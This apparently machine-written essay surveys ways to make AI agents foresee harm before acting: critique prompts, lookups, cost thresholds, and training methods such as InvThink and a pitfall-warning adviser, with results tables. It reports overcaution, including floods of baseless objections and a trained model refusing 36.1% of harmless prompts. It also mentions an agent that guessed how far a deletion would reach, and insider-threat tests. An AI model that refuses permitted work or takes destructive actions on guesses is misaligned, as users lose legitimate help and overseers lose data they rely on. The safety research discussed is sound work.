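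In people, asking for too many objections can even strengthen the view it is supposed to challenge. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, had students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of the students also learned which side had won. Some of these had to list two or ten ways the other side could have won. All of them then estimated how likely a victory would have seemed without knowing the result. These are the averages from the second experiment, with 79 students:

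| What the students did | Estimated probability of victory |
|---|---|
| Did not learn who won | 48% |
| Learned who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned who won, had to list two alternatives | 54% |
| Learned who won, had to list ten alternatives | 68% |

Students who knew how a war had ended saw the outcome as more predictable, and having to list ten other ways it could have ended made this bias worse. They found ten hard to think of, and apparently concluded that the war could hardly have gone differently. Listing two did not significantly reduce the bias. In a follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants listed four or twelve ways that a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. The longer list increased the bias unless people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

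A language model has no obvious feeling of difficulty and can write a tenth objection as fluently as the first, so a quota is more likely to fill the list with invented objections. A similar effect could still arise through the text itself, because a model that reads back ten objections, eight of them weak, might take this as evidence that the plan is sound. No experiment described here tests that, but asking for "up to three" objections reduces both risks.

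### What a missed harm has to cost

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are sound. The rates in this example are invented:

- A neutral check flags 50% of the harmful actions and 5% of the sound ones.
- An adversarial check, such as a devil's advocate prompt, flags 80% of the harmful actions and 30% of the sound ones.

The adversarial check catches 16 harmful actions instead of 10, but raises 294 false alarms instead of 49. Its precision is 5%, compared with 17% for the neutral check. Each of the six extra catches costs about 41 extra false alarms:

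(294 − 49) ÷ (16 − 10) = 245 ÷ 6 ≈ 41

The adversarial check is therefore worth using only if a missed harm is more than about 41 times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm takes a person two minutes to handle, a missed harm has to be worse than losing about 82 minutes of work. Overwriting a rough draft might not meet that threshold, but losing the last payroll backup would far exceed it, so low precision alone is not a reason to reject a check.

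This assumes that people keep reading the objections carefully. Someone who receives 310 objections, 294 of them baseless, may start approving actions out of habit. If they wrongly dismiss six of the 16 correct objections, the adversarial check prevents no more harm than the neutral one but still produces the extra false alarms.

An agent can limit the disruption from false alarms by reserving the adversarial check for irreversible actions and using the neutral check for the rest. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 actions are irreversible, and 10 of those are harmful. Alternatively, the agent can use the adversarial check everywhere but look up whether each objection is true before anyone acts on it. Suppose that, after these lookups, the agent upholds 90% of the flags on harmful actions and clears 90% of the false alarms.

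| Approach | Harmful actions caught, of 20 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral check for everything | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| Adversarial check for everything | 16 | 294 | 5% |
| Adversarial check for irreversible actions only | 13 | about 72 | 15% |
| Adversarial check for everything, then lookups | about 14 | about 29 | 33% |

Using the adversarial check only for irreversible actions catches three more harmful actions than the neutral check, with 7.5 extra false alarms per additional catch, compared with 41 when the adversarial check is used for every action. These three catches also matter most, because nobody could have undone the damage.

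Adding lookups does better than the neutral check on every measure in the table, although the agent has to investigate 310 flags. This result depends heavily on the assumed 90%. An agent can easily look up whether a scheduled job reads from a folder, but not whether somebody might want an old file next year.

### From objections to a decision

The lookups have the best experimental support, though it mostly concerns finding errors. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer that always retrieves the cited papers before judging the citations. On the astrophysics papers, it found 46.7% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. The other systems included the coding agent Claude Code, which could fetch papers but did not have to. The advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, which the models seem to know better. Developers should therefore make lookups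 compulsory, at least for facts that the model could not have learned in training. The lookups should be read-only so that checking an objection can't cause harm.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) deals more directly with false alarms. It describes a system for finding software flaws in which another critic must try to refute each reported flaw before it counts. This critic is also a kind of devil's advocate, but it argues against the objection instead of the plan, so it could dismiss real risks as readily as false alarms. The paper also cites research in which reviewing work in a fresh context was better than reviewing it in the same session, and extra rounds of review lowered quality. These findings favour a single critique in a separate context, followed by lookups.

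Requiring evidence for each objection takes less work. If the critic has to quote the notes or the folder listing, a simple program can check that the quotation exists. This would expose some invented facts, but it would not show whether the quotation supports the objection. PreFlect asks for quotations, but the researchers did not test the reviewer without them. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) evaluates a related rule, under which an agent changes an answer only if re-examining it or checkable grounds support the change. That study covers challenges from users, so the rule is reasonable for a critic's objections but has not been tested directly on them.

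If a lookup confirms an objection, the agent should revise the action or stop. If it disproves the objection, the agent can drop it. When the lookup settles nothing, the agent has to weigh the risk, and an objection is worth acting on if:

probability of harm × cost of harm > cost of acting on the objection

Suppose there is a 1% risk of losing the payroll records, which would mean 100 hours of extra work. The expected loss is one hour, so the agent should spend a few minutes testing a newer backup. Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the security team will need the old web server logs, and that doing without them would mean ten hours of extra work. The expected loss is 36 seconds, and asking the user might take five minutes. Asking would be worthwhile only if the true expected loss were more than eight times the estimate.

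Some evidence supports rating likelihood, since SafetyAnalyst became less accurate when Li and colleagues shuffled its likelihood labels. The case for rating reversibility, and for reserving the adversarial check for irreversible actions, rests on reasoning alone. The software, rather than the agent, should classify actions as irreversible, based on the tool and the type of storage. The agent in the PocketOS incident wrote that it had guessed how far its deletion would reach, so its own rating would have been unreliable.

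The prompt also needs to allow the critic to report no faults, though PreFlect's flag rate suggests that this alone may not prevent frequent objections. Allowing this can also lead to approval without real scrutiny. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, the weakest reviewer was asked about errors in a solution whose answer was 6, when the reference answer was 133. It answered "None" and restated the solution's reasoning in polished language. A developer could require the critic to list what it checked whenever it reports no faults, but none of these studies tests this.

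### A decision on the backups

Deleting the backups is irreversible, so the agent runs a premortem on the plan and looks up what it can. Using the inventory from earlier, the results might look like this:

| Objection | What the agent checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The old payroll backup is the only one that works | Restore tests | Confirmed |
| A rule protects the 2024 financial records | Retention policy | Confirmed, until 2031 |
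| Another team uses the sales exports | Access log | Confirmed |
| A yearly job may read the web server logs | All scheduled jobs | No such job |
| The notes mention a failed restore test in March | The notes | No such entry |
| The folder's documentation will be out of date | Nothing | True but harmless |
| The security team may need the old web server logs | Nothing available | Unresolved, but very unlikely |

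The agent replaces the original command with one that names each old web server log, so that it can't match any other file. It compares the names with the folder listing and then deletes the logs. If the server had cheaper storage, the agent could move the logs there instead, in case the security team needs them.

The agent then tells the user that it freed 60 GB instead of the expected 200 GB, and explains why it kept the other files. It also reports that every recent payroll backup has failed its restore test, which someone needs to fix whether or not the server needs more space.

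## Training a model to anticipate failure

A critique prompt only works if whoever deploys the agent includes it and the model follows it. The two reasoning models in Xu and colleagues' study rarely produced an informative critique when told to. If training teaches a model to look for harm before it acts, the habit no longer depends on the prompt. Training can also reward useful objections and penalise needless ones, which a prompt cannot do.

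The disadvantage of training is that mistakes are harder to undo. A developer can delete a bad prompt in seconds but has to retrain a model that has learned to object to everything. Many developers also can't train the model they use, because its owner offers it only as a service, though they can still train a second model to advise it.

### InvThink's three stages

Kim and colleagues turned their InvThink prompt, which has a model list harms, analyse consequences and set constraints before answering, into a training method:

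1. **Writing examples.** They took about 30,000 exchanges between people and language models from a content safety dataset. For each request, a stronger "teacher" model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the harms (2.4 on average), their consequences and the constraints. Each example ends with a safe answer that follows the constraints.
2. **Fine-tuning.** A smaller model learned to write the harms, consequences and constraints first, and then the answer.
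3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote four complete outputs for each request, and training made the ones with safer answers more likely. This stage used a fifth of the data.

Fine-tuning minimises the average of this loss over all the examples:

loss = −log p(z, y | x) = −log p(z | x) − log p(y | x, z)

Here x is the request, z is the list of harms, consequences and constraints, y is the safe answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to writing z or y. The first term trains the model to write the list, and the second trains it to answer in light of the list. This stage supervises the list only by comparing it with the teacher's, so if the teacher invented a harm, the model learns to list it too.

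The reward in the last stage depends on the answer alone:

r = 1 − (the answer's highest risk score in any category)

The risk scores come from the Moderation API, which automatically rates text for several kinds of harmful content. If an answer scores 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05 in three categories, its reward is 0.90. The formula does not include z.

### What an unrewarded list can teach

Training compares each output with the other three for the same request. Its advantage, which determines how strongly training favours or discourages it, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a user asks for help with clearing old backups and the model writes these four outputs (the example is invented):

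| Harm on the list | Reward for the answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the last working payroll backup (real) | 0.9 | +0.90 |
| A failing disk (made up) | 0.9 | +0.90 |
| None | 0.7 | −0.30 |
| Breach of a retention rule (real) | 0.5 | −1.51 |

The update applies to the whole output, including the list. It therefore reinforces the made-up disk failure as strongly as the real payroll risk, and makes the model less likely to repeat the correct point about the retention rule because a poor answer followed it.

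Over many examples, training should favour lists that lead to safer answers. But a list can lead to safer answers simply by making the model more likely to refuse, and an invented harm may prompt a refusal as well as a real one. The training also penalises the model for moving too far from its fine-tuned version, which probably keeps its lists similar to the teacher's without making them more accurate.

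A moderation service is also poorly suited to training agents because it scores text. A command that deletes a folder contains nothing violent or hateful, so it would presumably score as safe whatever the folder held. To train an agent this way, a developer would need a reward based on what the action does, for example when run in a simulator.

### Results for Qwen-3-8B

Kim and colleagues compared InvThink with ordinary safety training, which used the dataset's original requests and answers without any harm lists. These are the results for Qwen-3-8B:

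| Version | Harmfulness on TRIDENT (1 to 5) | Harmful insider-threat actions | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.12 | 7% | 0.61 |
| InvThink prompt, no training | 2.02 | 2% | Not reported |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.95 | 4% | 0.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.62 | 2% | Not reported |
| InvThink fine-tuning | 1.58 | 1% | 0.61 |
| InvThink fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.22 | 0% | 0.63 |

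The two stages of InvThink training together lowered harmfulness by 1.90 points, while ordinary training lowered it by 1.50. The harm lists can therefore account for at most the remaining 0.40 points, and perhaps less, because the InvThink examples also contained knowledge from a stronger teacher model, Gemini. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of the teacher's knowledge from that of the method. The final score was 1.43 with a different teacher, gpt-oss-safeguard, so the benefit does not depend entirely on Gemini.

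The choice of reward mattered about as much as the lists. When Kim and colleagues replaced the Moderation API with WildGuard, the final score was 1.62, slightly worse than the 1.58 from fine-tuning alone. Because WildGuard gives only a yes-or-no label, four answers that all pass get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

Reasoning accuracy is the average score on four tests of science, maths and general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it from 0.61 to 0.56. With InvThink training, it was still 0.61 after the first stage and 0.63 after both. These figures come from a single random seed, so the rise to 0.63 may be due to chance. They are better evidence that InvThink avoided a large loss than that it improved reasoning.

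#### Needless refusals

The fully trained model refused 36.1% of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts and 92.7% of its harmful ones. Kim and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward whenever the model refused a request that a safety judge rated safe. Refusals of harmless prompts fell to 32.0%, while refusals of harmful prompts barely changed, at 92.0%.

One possible reason for the small improvement is that rewards only matter relative to the rest of the group. If all four outputs refuse a harmless request, they all lose 0.3, so their rewards stay equal and the penalty has no effect.

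Kim and colleagues do not give the base model's refusal rate, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from training. Their comparison of harm lists and goal lists showed that fine-tuning on refusals can cause it. Everyday requests should trigger fewer refusals than XSTest prompts, but an agent that wrongly refused even a tenth of its tasks would be very annoying to use.

#### Zero harmful actions

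In the insider-threat tests, set in a simulated company, the fully trained models took no harmful actions in 100 trials with each of five seeds. This does not mean that the risk is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no harmful action in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)^100. Setting this to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Combining all five seeds would lower the upper limit from 3% to about 0.6% if the 500 trials were independent, but they repeated the same few scenarios. Even at 0.6%, an agent that faced 10,000 such situations would act harmfully in about 60.

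The improvement is also hard to attribute to the harm lists. The base model took harmful actions in only 7% of trials, and ordinary training had already reduced this to 2%. A difference between 2% and 0% in 100 trials could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues warn against reading the result as zero risk in wider use. They have not tested whether an attacker could exploit the trained habit by supplying a misleading harm list.

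### An adviser that warns of pitfalls

*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* keeps the agent unchanged and trains a separate adviser. The agent is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the adviser is based on the open model Qwen3.5-27B. Before each action, the adviser reads the task, the agent's history, the current state and the proposed action. It then does one of two things:

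- If it foresees no problem, it outputs "pass". The agent sees nothing and carries on.
- Otherwise, it writes a short forecast of what would go wrong. The agent reads this and either keeps the action or chooses another.

The adviser's instructions are to predict consequences, not give orders. One example in the instructions comes from ScienceWorld, a text-based game about science experiments. The task concerns the substance tin, and the agent is about to select a tin cup as its target, a choice it cannot undo. The example forecast is that selecting the cup would end the game with the wrong object, because the cup is a container made of tin.

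#### How the researchers built it

The researchers first tried an adviser that gave a forecast at every step, and found that the agent usually kept its original action. They took a sample of forecasts that had changed the agent's action and another of forecasts that had not. In the first sample, 76.8% warned of a failure, compared with 29.0% in the second. They therefore designed the final adviser to speak only when it foresees a pitfall, and trained it like this:

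1. The agent attempted each training task three times.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared a failed attempt with a successful one and found the first action that sent the failed attempt off course. It skipped failures that seemed to be bad luck.
3. It wrote a warning for that action, using only what the agent could have known at the time, and the other steps received the label "pass".
4. The adviser learned to reproduce these labels and warnings.
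5. In reinforcement learning, the adviser and agent attempted each task together eight times, and the adviser's reward depended on the outcome.

The comparison was different for tasks without a mix of successes and failures. If every attempt succeeded, Claude looked for avoidable detours. If every attempt failed, the agent tried again with the correct solution as guidance, to provide a success to compare with the failures.

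#### How often it warns

How often the adviser warned depended on the mix of labels in its training data. Most steps were labelled as passes, and an adviser trained on the original mix warned at only 3.2% of steps in ScienceWorld and 14.6% in WebArena-Lite, which uses 165 of WebArena's website tasks. The researchers removed some of the passes and chose the mix that gave the highest success rate. The resulting advisers warned at 26.4% of steps in ScienceWorld and 31.0% in WebArena-Lite.

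Including more warnings in the training data did not help. When the data had twice as many warnings as passes, the adviser gave warnings at 47.0% of steps in ScienceWorld, and the agent's success rate was 69.9%, compared with 72.3% for the chosen mix. All these rates are for the adviser before reinforcement learning, which may have changed how often it warns.

#### Effect on task success

The table shows average success rates over three runs. All the trained advisers in it had fine-tuning only, except in the last row.

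| Help for the agent | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| A successful attempt at a similar task | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| Forecast of the next observation at every step | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Forecast up to the next milestone at every step | 67.6% | 74.3% |
| Pitfall warnings | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Pitfall warnings after reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 80.4% |

After reinforcement learning, the adviser raised the agent's success rate by 24.3 percentage points in ScienceWorld and 7.7 points in WebArena-Lite, or about 13 more of the 165 web tasks. Before this training, its warnings were barely better than showing the agent an example of a similar task, so rewarding the adviser for the agent's success was important to the result. The trained adviser also helped four agent models it had not trained with, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

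The reward still doesn't measure whether each warning is correct. If the agent succeeds after one correct warning and two baseless ones, the adviser gets the same credit for all three. The researchers did not measure how many warnings were correct.

The larger limitation for safety is that a "pitfall" here means something that stops the agent from completing its task or wastes steps. Deleting the old backups frees the disk space, so a run that destroyed the last payroll backup would count as a success, and the adviser would learn to output "pass". A developer could use the same training procedure to prevent harm, but would have to count such a run as a failure.

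### Rewarding the forecast itself

*JANUS* (2026) comes closer to rewarding useful objections. It trains one model on two tasks. The model first reads the beginning of an agent's run and predicts safety-relevant events, such as a risky tool call or the agent going beyond its assignment. It then uses the beginning of the run and the forecast to judge whether the run is safe.

Training rewards a forecast for matching what happened next and for improving the safety verdict. Under the first part of the reward, forecasting a made-up disk failure should score worse than forecasting a real one. The second part discourages forecasts that are correct but irrelevant, such as "the agent will list another folder". InvThink's reward does not directly discourage either kind of forecast.

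*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) also gives feedback on the reasoning, for models that handle images as well as text. Its method compares the probability the model assigns to each word or part of a word with the probability it would assign if it were given written safety principles. This gives much more detailed feedback than a single score for the answer. But the method rewards the model for reasoning as it would with the principles, so a harm the model predicts could sound appropriate and still be wrong.

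A reward that trains models to consider consequences is hard to design. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) found that safety-trained models rely too much on superficial cues in wording and fail to reason about what would happen. It addressed this with fine-tuning and left outcome-based rewards to future work, describing reliable reward signals as a major challenge.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a Microsoft Research method that trains the whole decision, including whether to act. The agent makes a plan, checks it for safety, and then acts or refuses. Training compares pairs of complete runs and favours the better one, which can capture differences that a single safety score misses. The researchers tested MOSAIC on three small models, including Microsoft's Phi-4. Harmful behaviour fell by up to 50%, while performance on harmless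 tasks stayed the same or improved. These results suggest a better balance between safety and usefulness than InvThink's refusal rates do, although 50% is the best case and the two methods were tested differently.

### Whether agents use the forecasts

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents use predictions of harm. The predictors were general models with no special training in predicting harm. In one setup, the agent could consult a prediction and decide for itself. In another, the agent had to revise any action that the prediction blocked. The table shows safety scores on office-style digital tasks and the percentage of household tasks that agents completed with confirmed safety.

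| Agent | Digital: none / advice / gate | Household: none / advice / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

The gate improved safety for every agent on the digital tasks but only for Gemini on the household tasks. It used about six times as many tokens as running the agents without prediction on the digital tasks, and three times as many on the household tasks. Optional advice made little consistent difference. On the digital tasks, agents that consulted a prediction changed their action about 90% of the time, but safety improved in at most 20% of the cases that Zhao and colleagues assessed.

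They also found that safety gains could persist when they corrupted the predictions. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than the forecast's content, perhaps from having to reconsider the action at all, much as the word "Wait" helped the models in Tsui's tests. A developer who trains an adviser could check for this by giving the agent warnings from unrelated tasks. If those warnings make the agent just as safe, the improvement doesn't come from the adviser's ability to foresee harm.
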